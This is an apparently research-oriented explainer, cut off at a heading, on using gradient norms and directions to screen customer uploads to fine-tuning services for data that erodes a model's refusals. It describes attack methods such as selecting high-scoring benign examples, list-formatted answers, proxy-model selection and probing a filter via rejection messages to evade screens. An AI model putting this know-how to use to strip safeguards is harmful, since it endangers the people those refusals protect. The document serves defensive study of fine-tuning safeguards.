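# Can gradient statistics detect harmful fine-tuning data when attackers know the filter?

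## Fine-tuning services, safety training and what a gradient screen measures

In fine-tuning as a service, the owner of a large language model trains it further on data that a customer uploads, then hosts the result. The customer never handles the model itself. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes a process in which the customer writes a file of example prompts with the responses the model should give, uploads it, starts a training job on a chosen base model, and then sends requests to the customised model. Businesses buy this service to fit a model to a house style, a classification task or the vocabulary of a trade.

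Before a customer fine-tunes a base model, the model has gone through safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training data as harmful prompts paired with refusals. Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes the model less likely to refuse such requests, whether or not the customer intended it.

A gradient screen is one proposed safeguard. For each uploaded example, the provider computes a gradient, a vector that describes how the example would change the model. The provider then rejects or flags examples whose gradient is unusually long, points in a suspicious direction or has an unusual shape. Such a rule may fail on data designed to pass it, even if it works well on other data.

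### How little data it takes

*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a 2024 policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to disrupt a model's safety mechanisms, at very little cost. OpenAI's minimum for a training file is also ten examples.

In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained the open model Llama2-7B to refuse harmful questions. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of a sentiment-classification task, replacing a varying share of them with harmful questions and compliant answers. The model gave more harmful answers as that share rose, but its accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed. A provider that checked only performance on the customer's task would therefore have missed the damage. Huang and colleagues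 also cite several studies in which entirely benign data weakened refusals, so some of the risk comes from uploads with no harmful examples for a screen to find.

### Who controls what

In Huang and colleagues' threat model, the customer controls the whole dataset and nothing else. The provider holds the model, chooses the training algorithm and its settings, and may filter or alter the upload. The provider also has two collections of examples to help it design a defence. One pairs harmful questions with safe answers and is used for the safety training itself. The other pairs harmful questions with harmful answers and must differ from the attacker's data, because testing a defence is uninformative if the defender already has the attack data. A gradient screen can compare an upload against such collections, using them as reference sets of examples known to be safe or unsafe.

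Real services give customers somewhat more control. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, customers can set the number of passes over the data and a multiplier on the learning rate, which is the size of each training step. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* offers both settings and a choice of adapter size, which determines how many parameters training can change. These options matter to a gradient screen because the total change to the model depends on the gradient, the step size and the number of repetitions, so limiting gradient length alone does not limit that change. Tinker, a Thinking Machines product, goes much further by letting customers control the loss function and the training loop on models with public weights, according to VentureBeat.

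Instead of screening the data, a provider could repair the model by repeating safety training after each fine-tuning job. Huang and colleagues say providers do not usually do this because it costs too much to run for every customer and can undo the customisation the customer paid for. The provider also has a legal interest in stopping a harmful job early, because any harmful answer will come from its own servers.

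### What providers disclose

None of the providers' documents considered here describes a gradient screen. Some describe checks on the uploaded text or on the finished model's behaviour, and others describe neither.

The 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, Microsoft scans the data for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content, and the job fails if the scan finds any above a set severity. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the new model, and Microsoft blocks deployment if the model produces harmful content at more than an acceptable rate.

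OpenAI's published account of its safety checks concentrates on the finished model. *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 safety categories, including illicit advice, harassment and instructions for self-harm, each with a pass threshold. OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many test cases in any category. It evidently screens the uploaded training data too. In a thread on its developer forum titled *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained of an "unsafe training file" error on data the customer considered entirely clean, and wrote that OpenAI had never explained what triggers it.

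The other providers disclose less. Customers who fine-tune Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud may receive a message, reproduced in AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues*, that automated tests have flagged the job as possibly inconsistent with Anthropic's terms. AWS does not describe the tests. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), published when the service opened, says that the company's fine-tuning technique preserves the model's low risk of harmful outputs, but does not explain how. Google Cloud describes no safety check on the uploaded data or the tuned model. These omissions prove little, since a provider has good reason to keep a working filter secret.

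The disclosed checks have already failed in tests. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran eight known attacks through OpenAI's service and found that all of them evaded the existing defences. Content filters are weakest when every example looks harmless on its own. Gradient screens are attractive mainly for these cases, because a gradient measures how an example would change the model, whatever its wording.

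OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and no customer will be able to start a job from 6 January 2027, although existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. By contrast, Microsoft (2026) announced in April that customers could train one of its hosted models from more than 13 regions at lower prices.

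### From a training example to a gradient

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score z_j for every token j in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The training example contains some particular token y at that position. Cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of error, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to y. Writing out the softmax gives

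ℓ = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Differentiating with respect to each score gives

∂ℓ/∂z_j = p_j − t_j

where t_j is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. The gradient at the output is therefore the predicted probabilities minus the target. Its entry for the correct token is −(1 − p_y), and its other entries are positive and add up to 1 − p_y. It follows that the length of this vector always lies between 1 − p_y and about 1.41 times that amount. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 produces a vector of length 0.10 to 0.14, and a token at 0.01 produces one about ten times as long. Below that the length barely grows, because 1 − p_y cannot exceed 1. The loss itself has no such ceiling.

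What a screen scores is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The chain rule supplies it:

g = Σ_l J_lᵀ (p_l − t_l)

Here l runs over the tokens of the answer, and the matrix J_l describes how the scores at position l change with each parameter. The sum g is the per-example gradient, and training moves the parameters a small step in the direction −g. For a model with seven billion parameters, each uploaded example has a gradient with seven billion entries, which takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Screens therefore tend to keep a summary of the gradient, or compute it for only one layer or a small adapter.

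### Why harmful answers might stand out

Suppose a customer's file contains a dangerous request followed by an answer that begins "Sure". A model with good refusal training might give the token "Sorry" a probability of 0.98 at that point and "Sure" a probability of 0.005. The output gradient then has an entry of −0.995 for "Sure" and +0.98 for "Sorry", and a length of about 1.4. If the file had contained "Sorry" instead, the length would have been less than 0.03. This gap is an intended result of safety training. Nguyen and colleagues observe that minimising the loss on refusals forces the model to keep a high loss on harmful answers. A high loss means the model gives those answers a low probability, which makes the gradient at the output large.

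The argument has three weak points. It applies only to the tokens at which the model would have refused, gradient size also varies with a token's position in the answer, and a large gradient shows only that the model gave the token a low probability, which can happen with harmless data too. A hospital's private billing codes or text in a little-written language can just as easily put the correct token at a probability of 0.005, and a screen that measures only gradient length cannot distinguish them from the bomb recipe.

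The remaining weakness is the matrix J_l, which can turn a large error at the output into a small gradient in the parameters. Nguyen and colleagues use this in their own defence. During safety training, they move the model into a region where the loss on harmful examples is high but nearly flat, so the gradients of those examples are negligible when the customer's training begins. This protects the model against the first steps of an attack, but it would also remove the signal that a size-based screen depends on. Gradient length depends on the model as well as the example, so a threshold tuned on one model may be of little use on another.

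### Size, direction and shape

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, and it indicates how large a change training on the example would make to the model. A screen based on the norm needs an estimate of what length is normal, but not examples of harmful data.

Gradient similarity measures how closely two gradients point the same way, using either their dot product, which also depends on their lengths, or their cosine, which ignores length. The vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) have lengths of 5 and 0.5 but a cosine of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have equal lengths and a cosine of 0. After one small training step of size η on example a, the loss on example b changes by approximately −η (g_a · g_b), where g_a and g_b are the loss gradients for the two examples. If b is a harmful answer from the provider's reference set, a large positive dot product predicts that training on the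 customer's example will make that answer more likely.

A reference set of harmful examples helps only if different harmful examples push the model's weights in similar directions, and some evidence suggests that they do. When Huang and colleagues trained a model only on harmful data, its loss also fell on harmful examples outside its training set. Training on the sentiment task left the model's harmfulness almost unchanged. However, their test used one family of harmful questions and answers, and an attacker can write examples unlike those in the reference set.

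Shape describes how the change spreads over the parameters. The vectors (5, 0) and (3, 4) have the same length, but the first puts everything into one coordinate. For a whole weight matrix, one can split the gradient into independent patterns whose strengths are its singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, with σ_1 the largest. If the share σ_1² / Σσ_i² is near 1, a single pattern accounts for almost all of the change. Multiplying the gradient by ten does not change this share. Shape is most interesting for backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, because learning one fixed link between trigger and response may leave an unusually simple pattern.

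An attacker who brings one of these quantities into the normal range may not have changed the others. But all three describe the model at the time the provider computes them, and a provider that screens uploads computes them before fine-tuning has changed the model.

### An outlier among what?

A value is "unusually large" only in comparison with a population of other values. Defences against data poisoning, the older field that many of these ideas come from, generally assume that the attacker controls a small share of the dataset, called the corruption fraction, and that honest people supplied the rest. In a fine-tuning service, one customer supplies the entire dataset, so the corruption fraction can be anything up to 100%.

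Suppose a user uploads 50 examples, and harmless ones have a gradient norm of about 2 while harmful ones have a norm of about 10. If 5 are harmful, the median is 2 and the harmful examples are far above it. If 30 are harmful, the median is 10, and a rule that removes the examples furthest from the median will remove the harmless ones. If all 50 are harmful, none stand out. OpenAI recommends starting with about 50 examples and sets a minimum of ten. Even when the user is honest, 50 examples give only a rough idea of what is normal, and ten give a rougher one.

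The provider can instead compare the upload with data the customer did not write. If it uses a fixed reference set of ordinary examples, the attacker cannot control the baseline, but this penalises specialised customers, who need fine-tuning because their data differs from ordinary text. Pooling statistics from many past customers would cover a wider range of normal data. That would require keeping statistics from each upload, but Microsoft tells its customers that its evaluations retain only the final verdict on the model.

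### Most alarms are false

Harmful uploads are presumably rare, so even an accurate screen can flag mostly harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful uploads a screen catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless uploads it wrongly flags. Suppose 10 of 10,000 uploads are harmful, and a screen has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On average, it would catch 9.5 harmful uploads and wrongly flag about 100 harmless ones, so about 91% of flagged uploads would be harmless.

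| | Uploads | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9.5 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109.4 |

About 9% of the flagged uploads (9.5 of 109.4) are harmful. That may be acceptable if a person reviews each one, since 109 files are far fewer than 10,000. If the provider rejects them automatically, it turns away about ten honest customers for every attacker. Recall of 95% is also optimistic. An audit of finished models by Egler and colleagues detected 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. At the same base rate, about 5% of the models it flagged would be harmful.

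These figures are for whole uploads, but gradient screens usually score single examples. If a screen wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples, independently of one another, it will flag at least one example in about 40% of clean 50-example uploads and in almost every clean 1,000-example upload. The provider must then either silently delete the flagged examples and train on the rest, or decide how many flagged examples are enough to reject an upload.

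Attackers who adapt their data to the screen lower its recall, but the number of false positives stays the same because honest customers don't adapt theirs. At 20% recall, the screen in the table would raise roughly 102 alarms, only two of them for harmful uploads.

### What the attacker may know

An adaptive attacker designs the attack around what they know of the defence, and how much they know can vary widely. An attacker who knows only that a screen exists has reason to be cautious but doesn't know what to disguise. If they know the provider measures gradient length, for example, they know which property of the data has to look ordinary, and if they also know the threshold, they know how ordinary it has to look.

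The model's weights are more useful to an attacker than either, because anyone who has them can compute the same gradients in private and test a dataset before uploading it. Anyone can do this if the weights are public. If the model is closed, the attacker has to use another model as a stand-in, and experiments are needed to find out whether gradient scores carry over between the two models.

Attackers who lack the weights and thresholds can partly make up for it by uploading data repeatedly and seeing what the filter rejects. Current services give fairly detailed verdicts. OpenAI reports which safety categories a model failed. Microsoft also names the categories, and does not charge for a job that fails its checks. A customer's post, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), reproduces a rejection that gave the type of harm, a count of 70 and a field for sample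 line numbers. Ayala needed the flagged lines to build a classifier, a legitimate purpose, and honest customers cannot tell what to fix without such details. A gradient screen that reported its results in the same way would also help attackers.

The statistic is the hardest of these facts to keep secret, because the screens come from published papers. An evaluation in which the attacker does not know the statistic is still useful for estimating how well the screen catches customers who upload harmful data by accident, which Huang and colleagues consider the more common case.

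## Scoring examples by gradient size: the Self-Inf-N experiments

Gradient size is the simplest of these statistics, and the most direct evidence linking it to safety damage comes from research on attacks. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether some examples in a harmless dataset weaken refusals much more than others, and used gradient size to find them. They reasoned that a safety-trained model fits ordinary data well, so examples that fit badly should push its parameters furthest from their safe state, even if the examples are harmless. If so, a provider could compute the same score and remove the highest-scoring examples.

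### From gradient norm to Self-Inf-N

The self-influence of an example z is the dot product of its gradient with itself, which estimates how much training on z changes the loss on z:

Self-Inf(z) = g_z · g_z = ‖g_z‖²

An example's self-influence is its gradient norm squared, so ranking examples by either self-influence or norm gives the same order. Researchers had already used self-influence to find mislabelled training data, because an example with a wrong label tends to have an unusually large influence on itself.

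Guan and colleagues found that the raw score favoured very short answers. They therefore added a term for the number of tokens in the answer a, and called the result Self-Inf-N:

Self-Inf-N(z) = log(‖g_z‖² + 1) + log(len(a) + 1)

Self-influence in their data typically ran from about 100 to 1,000,000, so adding 1 to it makes little difference, and the score is close to the logarithm of the squared gradient norm times the answer length. With natural logarithms, a one-token answer with a gradient norm of 300 scores 12.1, lower than a 100-token answer with a norm of 60, which scores 12.8. Because a moderately large gradient and a long answer can together produce a high score, results for Self-Inf-N don't exactly show how gradient norm alone would perform.

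### What 100 harmless examples did

The experiment used two public datasets of instructions and answers. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote the 15,000 examples in Dolly, and an OpenAI model generated the 52,000 in Alpaca. Guan and colleagues first removed refusals and used a keyword search to remove explicitly harmful entries. They scored the remaining examples on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained open model from Meta, and fine-tuned that model on the 100 examples with the highest Self-Inf-N scores. They then gave it 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, and GPT-4 graded each response from 1 (very safe) to 5 (very harmful). The table gives averages over three runs.

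| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.18 |
| 100 random examples from Dolly | 1.21 |
| 100 random examples from Alpaca | 1.13 |
| All of Dolly | 1.61 |
| All of Alpaca | 1.38 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.55 |
| 100 top-scoring examples from Dolly | 3.71 |
| 100 top-scoring examples from Alpaca | 3.47 |

The top-scoring examples did about as much damage as openly harmful data, while random examples did almost none. Selecting examples by their similarity to known harmful and safe data worked about as well, at 3.40 for Dolly and 3.52 for Alpaca.

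The drop in general performance would not have revealed the attack. Training on the selected Dolly examples lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, from 5.40 to 3.48, but training on random ones instead lowered it to 2.91.

Fine-tuning on examples selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened refusals in Qwen-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, Llama-3-8B, and the 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2. An attacker without access to a provider's weights could use a public model to select examples. It is less clear that a provider could save money by screening uploads on a small model. The experiment tested whether the damage transferred, not whether the large gradients did, and an example can damage a second model without having a large gradient there.

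Guan and colleagues also tried several mitigations. Content-moderation tools did not flag the selected examples. Mixing safety examples into the training data worked better, and as few as five reduced harmfulness. Adding more reduced harmfulness further when the examples contained explicit refusals, but slightly increased it when they were mostly neutral answers. The same difference appeared with Lisa, a defence that alternates between training on the customer's data and on the provider's safety data. Lisa failed with its default safety data but kept harmfulness between 1.01 and 1.52 with refusals. The researchers did not test a gradient screen that removes the highest-scoring examples before training.

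### Short answers and honest customers

Over 90% of the examples that raw self-influence selected had very short answers. One was a question about how many strings a violin has, with the answer "Four". A few appeared to be test entries that Dolly's writers had forgotten to delete. After training on such data, the model answered harmful questions in a word or two, which limited the harm it could do. Its MT-Bench score also fell to about 1.6.

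*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this length bias to two positions in the answer. The first token has a high loss because an answer can begin in many ways. In a short answer, the end-of-text token also has a high loss, because the model has learned to predict more text. Standard fine-tuning averages the loss over the answer's tokens, so these two high losses raise the average more in a short answer. If the first and last tokens each have a loss of 6 and all others have a loss of 1, a two-token answer averages 6 and a 100-token answer averages 1.1. In Dolly, losses ranged from 2 to 12 for the shortest answers (4 to 9 tokens), but mostly from 1 to 4 for answers of 40 tokens or more.

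Averaging also directly shortens the gradients of long answers. If each of L tokens contributes a gradient of length s, and these gradients point in unrelated directions, their average has a squared length of s²/L. The length term in Self-Inf-N roughly multiplies this by L, which gives s² again. The correction is imperfect because real token gradients vary in length. A screen that summed the token gradients instead of averaging them would tend to flag long answers.

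A threshold on the raw norm would therefore penalize customers with short answers the most. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) computed gradient norms for 10,000 Dolly examples on the open model Qwen2.5-7B and divided the examples into three groups.

| Average | Low norm | Moderate norm | High norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.35 | 3.89 | 16.77 |
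| Loss | 1.67 | 2.33 | 5.23 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 201.7 | 54.6 | 11.5 |

Classification tasks made up 28.6% of the high-norm group, and questions about a supplied passage made up another 15.2%. Bach and colleagues see no fairness problem in filtering these out, because the large gradients come from the format of the answers, not their subject or anyone's demographic group. But on a commercial service, a company that sorts support tickets into categories may upload thousands of examples with single-word answers. A fixed threshold of 10 might reject most of those examples while passing nearly all of an essay-writing customer's file.

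The filter that Bach and colleagues propose avoids that outcome by comparing examples within each batch of training data. It discards examples with extreme losses, then keeps the fifth of the batch with norms closest to the median. Every customer would therefore keep a fifth of its data, including the ticket-sorting company and a customer whose entire upload was harmful.

The filter did reduce the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each of four harmless datasets, the model complied with an average of 36.7% of harmful requests after ordinary training, 31.1% after training on a random selection and 10.2% after training with the filter. Training with the filter took about 50% longer. A provider could also compare each example only with harmless answers of similar length. The filter should then wrongly flag fewer short answers, but the provider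 would need reference data for each length and probably for each kind of task.

### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

A harmless one-word answer can weaken refusals because refusals take place at the start of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changes a model's first few output tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

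Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers and measured the loss and gradient norm at each token position. Both were much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six.

These results link gradient norm to refusal. A compliant answer differs most from the model's predictions at the early tokens, where the model would have begun to refuse, so the largest changes fall on the tokens that determine whether it refuses. According to Guan and colleagues, very short answers do damage even when harmless because they consist almost entirely of these early tokens.

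Qi and colleagues tested whether changes at these positions cause the damage by altering the training objective to penalise large changes in the probabilities of the first five tokens. The penalty reduced the success rate of the harmful-data attack from 88.9% to 4.6%. Fine-tuning on a harmless summarisation dataset raised the rate to 23.4% under ordinary training but only to 3.2% with the penalty, and summary quality hardly changed (50.1 against 51.7). Changes to the first tokens therefore seem to cause much of the damage from both kinds of data.

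The gradient norm of a whole example may not reveal which examples are harmful. Suppose a harmful answer has 300 tokens, and the gradients of the first five have length 10 and the rest length 1. If they point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about 0.09. A harmless answer with three token gradients of length 5, likewise unrelated in direction, has an average of length 2.9, roughly 30 times as long. Scoring only the opening tokens would remove this dilution, but Wang and colleagues found high losses on the first token of harmless answers too, so some false alarms would remain.

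### Do damaging examples have large gradients?

Guan and colleagues chose examples with high scores and measured the damage. A provider needs to know how many of the damaging examples have large gradients, because that determines a screen's recall. Suppose 1,000 examples in a dataset can weaken refusals, but only 100 of those have unusually large gradients. Training on those 100 would cause severe damage, but a screen that removed them would have a recall of only 10%.

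Gradient size can distinguish openly harmful examples from benign ones on a model with ordinary safety training, where Nguyen and colleagues measured larger gradients for the harmful examples. The order reversed on a model trained with their own alignment method. Providers also have less need for the gradient norm with such text, because three moderation models that Guan and colleagues tested flagged between 91 and 95 of 100 openly harmful examples from their wording alone.

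Gradient size only partly predicts how much fine-tuning on harmless data damages a model's safety. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two models on sets of 3,000 Dolly examples, chosen for the largest gradients, for gradient norms nearest the median, or at random. They then measured how often each fine-tuned model complied with 520 harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
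| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Norms nearest the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest norms | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Larger gradients were associated with more damage in both models, but the examples with ordinary gradients still more than doubled the rate for Qwen2.5-7B. In the longer test on four datasets, training only on the 20% of examples with the smallest gradient norms led to average rates of 8.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and 13.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. The high-norm examples in Dolly also have much shorter answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a large gradient from the effect of training a model that usually gives long answers to give short ones.

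A test of gradient direction showed a similar limit. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that training on the 100 harmless examples with the least gradient conflict did less damage than training on 100 random ones, but still did not preserve the model's refusals. The paper attributes this to the general drift of the parameters during harmless fine-tuning. Drift depends on the whole training run, so a filter that scores examples one by one could pass all of them and the model could still become less safe. None of these tests used data designed to defeat a filter. An adaptive attacker could look for low-norm poisons, which are harmful examples with gradients no larger than normal.

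### How well the score ranks risk

If a high score measured risk, fine-tuning on lower-scoring examples should do steadily less damage. Wang and colleagues tested this for Self-Inf-N and several other scores on three models and two datasets. For each combination, they ranked the examples, took five groups of 1,000 from the highest-scoring to the lowest, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group. The table gives the attack success rates for Self-Inf-N on CategoricalHarmfulQA, a benchmark of harmful questions.

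| Model and dataset | Group 1 (highest) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 48.4% | 34.7% | 7.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 2.9% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 22.9% | 38.7% | 27.6% | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 77.3% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 56.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 3.5% | 4.6% | 0.9% | 7.1% | 1.6% |
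| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 3.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

The rate did not fall steadily in any of the six cases. A single noisy result can break a steady fall, but Self-Inf-N also does poorly on less demanding tests. The highest-scoring group did the most damage in only two cases, compared with about one expected from random ordering. In three cases it did less damage than the lowest-scoring group. For Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, the lowest-scoring group did the most damage, so a provider that removed the highest-scoring group and kept the lowest would have kept the most damaging data.

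Self-Inf-N also failed on two other safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, where it did not put the groups in order in any of the six cases. Its apparent success in separating the top and bottom groups for Qwen3-8B on Dolly also disappeared. On AdvBench, the highest-scoring group produced a success rate of 3.7% and the lowest-scoring group 9.0%.

These results are compatible with the severe damage that Guan and colleagues found, because Guan's team trained on only the 100 highest-scoring examples. In their tests, harmfulness declined as they extended the selection beyond about 100. They also updated all the model's parameters, whereas Wang and colleagues trained a small adapter. Self-Inf-N may identify a few very damaging examples with the highest scores but be little help in judging the rest. A provider could easily remove those few examples, but could not assume that everything below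 the threshold is safe.

The two teams disagree more directly about short answers. Guan and colleagues found that training on answers of fewer than four tokens made Llama-2-7B-Chat much more harmful. When Wang and colleagues split Dolly into five groups by answer length and trained Qwen3-8B on each, the group with the shortest answers, averaging three tokens, produced the lowest attack success rate, 1.82%. The studies used different models, training methods, sample sizes and judges. The difference in judges may matter because a one-word reply to a harmful question is hard to grade. Since short answers reliably produce large gradients without reliably causing damage, a norm threshold could turn away the ticket-sorting company without improving safety.

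Wang and colleagues instead propose a score that ignores gradient size. It rescales the update for each part of the model to the same length, then compares its direction with the directions that lead towards a safer model and a more harmful one. The success rate fell steadily from the top group to the bottom in 10 of 12 tests. This result somewhat overstates how well the score works, because the researchers sometimes switched to a different saved version of the model when their first choice ranked the data badly. Their comparison with and without rescaling is more informative about gradient size. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the top group's success rate was 68.7 percentage points above the bottom group's with rescaling. Without it, the gap was only 12.5 points and the groups in between were no longer in order.

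## Scoring examples by gradient direction: from anchor sets to SafeTulu

The direction of an example's gradient indicates which behaviours training on it would strengthen, but a provider needs another gradient to compare it with, and the obvious choice is that of an unsafe answer. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) used this comparison to rank the harmless examples in Alpaca and Dolly. Like Guan and colleagues with Self-Inf-N, He, Xia and Henderson were looking for the examples that would damage refusals most, which a provider would want to remove.

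### Harmful and safe anchors

He and colleagues took ten requests about illegal activities and paired each with a harmful answer and a safe one. They averaged the gradients of the ten harmful answers to get g_harm and those of the ten safe answers to get g_safe. These averages are the anchors. The score of an example z is its similarity to the first minus its similarity to the second:

score(z) = g_z · g_harm − g_z · g_safe = g_z · (g_harm − g_safe)

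The right-hand side shows that the two anchors combine into one fixed direction, so scoring an example takes one gradient and one dot product. Raw gradients favoured short answers, so the researchers first scaled each gradient to the same norm. They also computed the loss over only the first ten tokens of each answer, where a refusal would normally appear.

The subtraction matters because the harmful and safe answers follow the same request. At the first token of the answer, the model's predicted probabilities p_1 and the matrix J_1 are therefore the same for both. Leaving aside the scaling, that token contributes the following to the difference between the anchors:

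J_1ᵀ(p_1 − t_harm) − J_1ᵀ(p_1 − t_safe) = J_1ᵀ(t_safe − t_harm)

The predictions cancel, leaving the gradient of the model's score for "Sorry" minus its score for "Sure". Training moves the parameters against an example's gradient, so if that gradient has a positive dot product with this vector, training on the example makes "Sorry" less likely relative to "Sure". At later tokens, the predictions don't cancel as neatly because the two answers already contain different words.

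To test the ranking, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on either the 100 highest-scoring or the 100 lowest-scoring examples and gave each resulting model 520 harmful requests. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-3.5 graded as fully harmful, averaged over five runs.

| Anchors | Alpaca, highest | Alpaca, lowest | Dolly, highest | Dolly, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 4.9% | 47.9% |
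| Harmful and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

For comparison, 100 random examples produced rates of 13.0% for Alpaca and 8.2% for Dolly, and 100 openly harmful examples produced 65.8%. With only the harmful anchor, the ranking was useless on Alpaca and backwards on Dolly. He and colleagues suspect that other factors confound the simple similarity. The algebra above suggests one possibility, that a harmful answer's gradient also reflects the topic and the model's general predictions. Subtracting the gradient of a safe answer to the same request removes much of that.

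### Why lists and arithmetic score highly

In Alpaca, 45 of the 100 highest-scoring examples were requests for a list, and about half of the top Dolly answers began in a list format. When the researchers used hate speech for the anchors instead of illegal activities, 32 of the top 100 Alpaca examples were maths or unit-conversion questions.

The list format itself seems to cause some of the harm. He et al. took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by adding "1." at the start. The attack success rate after fine-tuning rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They conjecture that such examples teach the model to start with something other than a refusal, which fits the earlier evidence that refusals depend on the first few tokens.

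This is awkward for a provider, since a company that builds a maths tutor will naturally upload arithmetic. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, raised the model's attack success rate from 0% to 41.0%. The 100 lowest-scoring examples raised it to 19.4%, which is less but still considerable harm. They also seem to have taught the model less maths. Its accuracy rose from 18.4% to 21.0% with the random examples, but only to 19.2% with the lowest-scoring ones. Ranking examples within a customer's upload could therefore reduce the damage, but the customer might lose most of the benefit.

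The differences in direction are also small. The average cosine with the harmful gradients was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random examples. A fixed threshold would have to separate values within a narrow range.

### SimpleLoRIF: making the comparison cheap

He and colleagues worked with datasets of up to about 52,000 examples. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) wanted to score nearly a million. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, simplifies LoRIF, an existing technique that estimates the influence of training examples from compressed gradients.

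The compression begins inside each linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. For a given example, every token t has an input vector x_t and an error vector δ_t at the layer's output, and the gradient for the weights is

G = Σ_t δ_t x_tᵀ

If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 3,000 outputs, G has three million entries. SimpleLoRIF avoids building G. It multiplies x_t and δ_t by fixed random matrices that shrink each to 32 numbers, then combines them into a 32-by-32 matrix M. Random projection preserves dot products on average, so examples with similar gradients should still look similar.

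SimpleLoRIF then keeps only the strongest pattern in M, writing it as the product of two vectors, M ≈ u vᵀ. This takes 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024. The similarity between examples a and b is a sum over layers:

s(a, b) = Σ_l (u_l(a) · u_l(b)) (v_l(a) · v_l(b))

This equals the dot product of the two simplified gradients. It leaves out everything except the strongest pattern, so it works best when that pattern accounts for most of the gradient.

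SimpleLoRIF's largest saving in computation comes from using only part of the model. A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of similar blocks, and computing a gradient normally means passing the error backwards from the last block to the first. SimpleLoRIF stops after the last four. Reddy and colleagues chose four by testing, on maths problems, how well gradient similarity predicted which questions a model would newly answer correctly after training. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684, two gave 0.65, and six or eight improved little on four. They did not choose the blocks for their relevance to safety, so a different number might work better for that purpose.

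Finally, the method ranks the training examples against a large set of unsafe answers. Reddy and colleagues took 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safe and unsafe responses, and clustered them by gradient similarity. The method scores each training example by its similarity to the nearest cluster, because a single average might represent neither fraud nor violence well. Unlike He and colleagues, they don't subtract a safe anchor, and they use the whole answer instead of the first ten tokens. LoRIF also corrects for the curvature of the loss, but SimpleLoRIF omits this correction because a filter only needs to rank examples.

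Processing 939,343 examples with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, took 61 minutes on eight H100s, Nvidia chips for data centres. Each chip processed about 32 examples per second, so one chip could process a 1,000-example upload in about half a minute. If processing time grew in proportion to model size, an 8-billion-parameter model would take roughly 13 times as long, which would still be affordable for a paid service.

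### The insecure-code test

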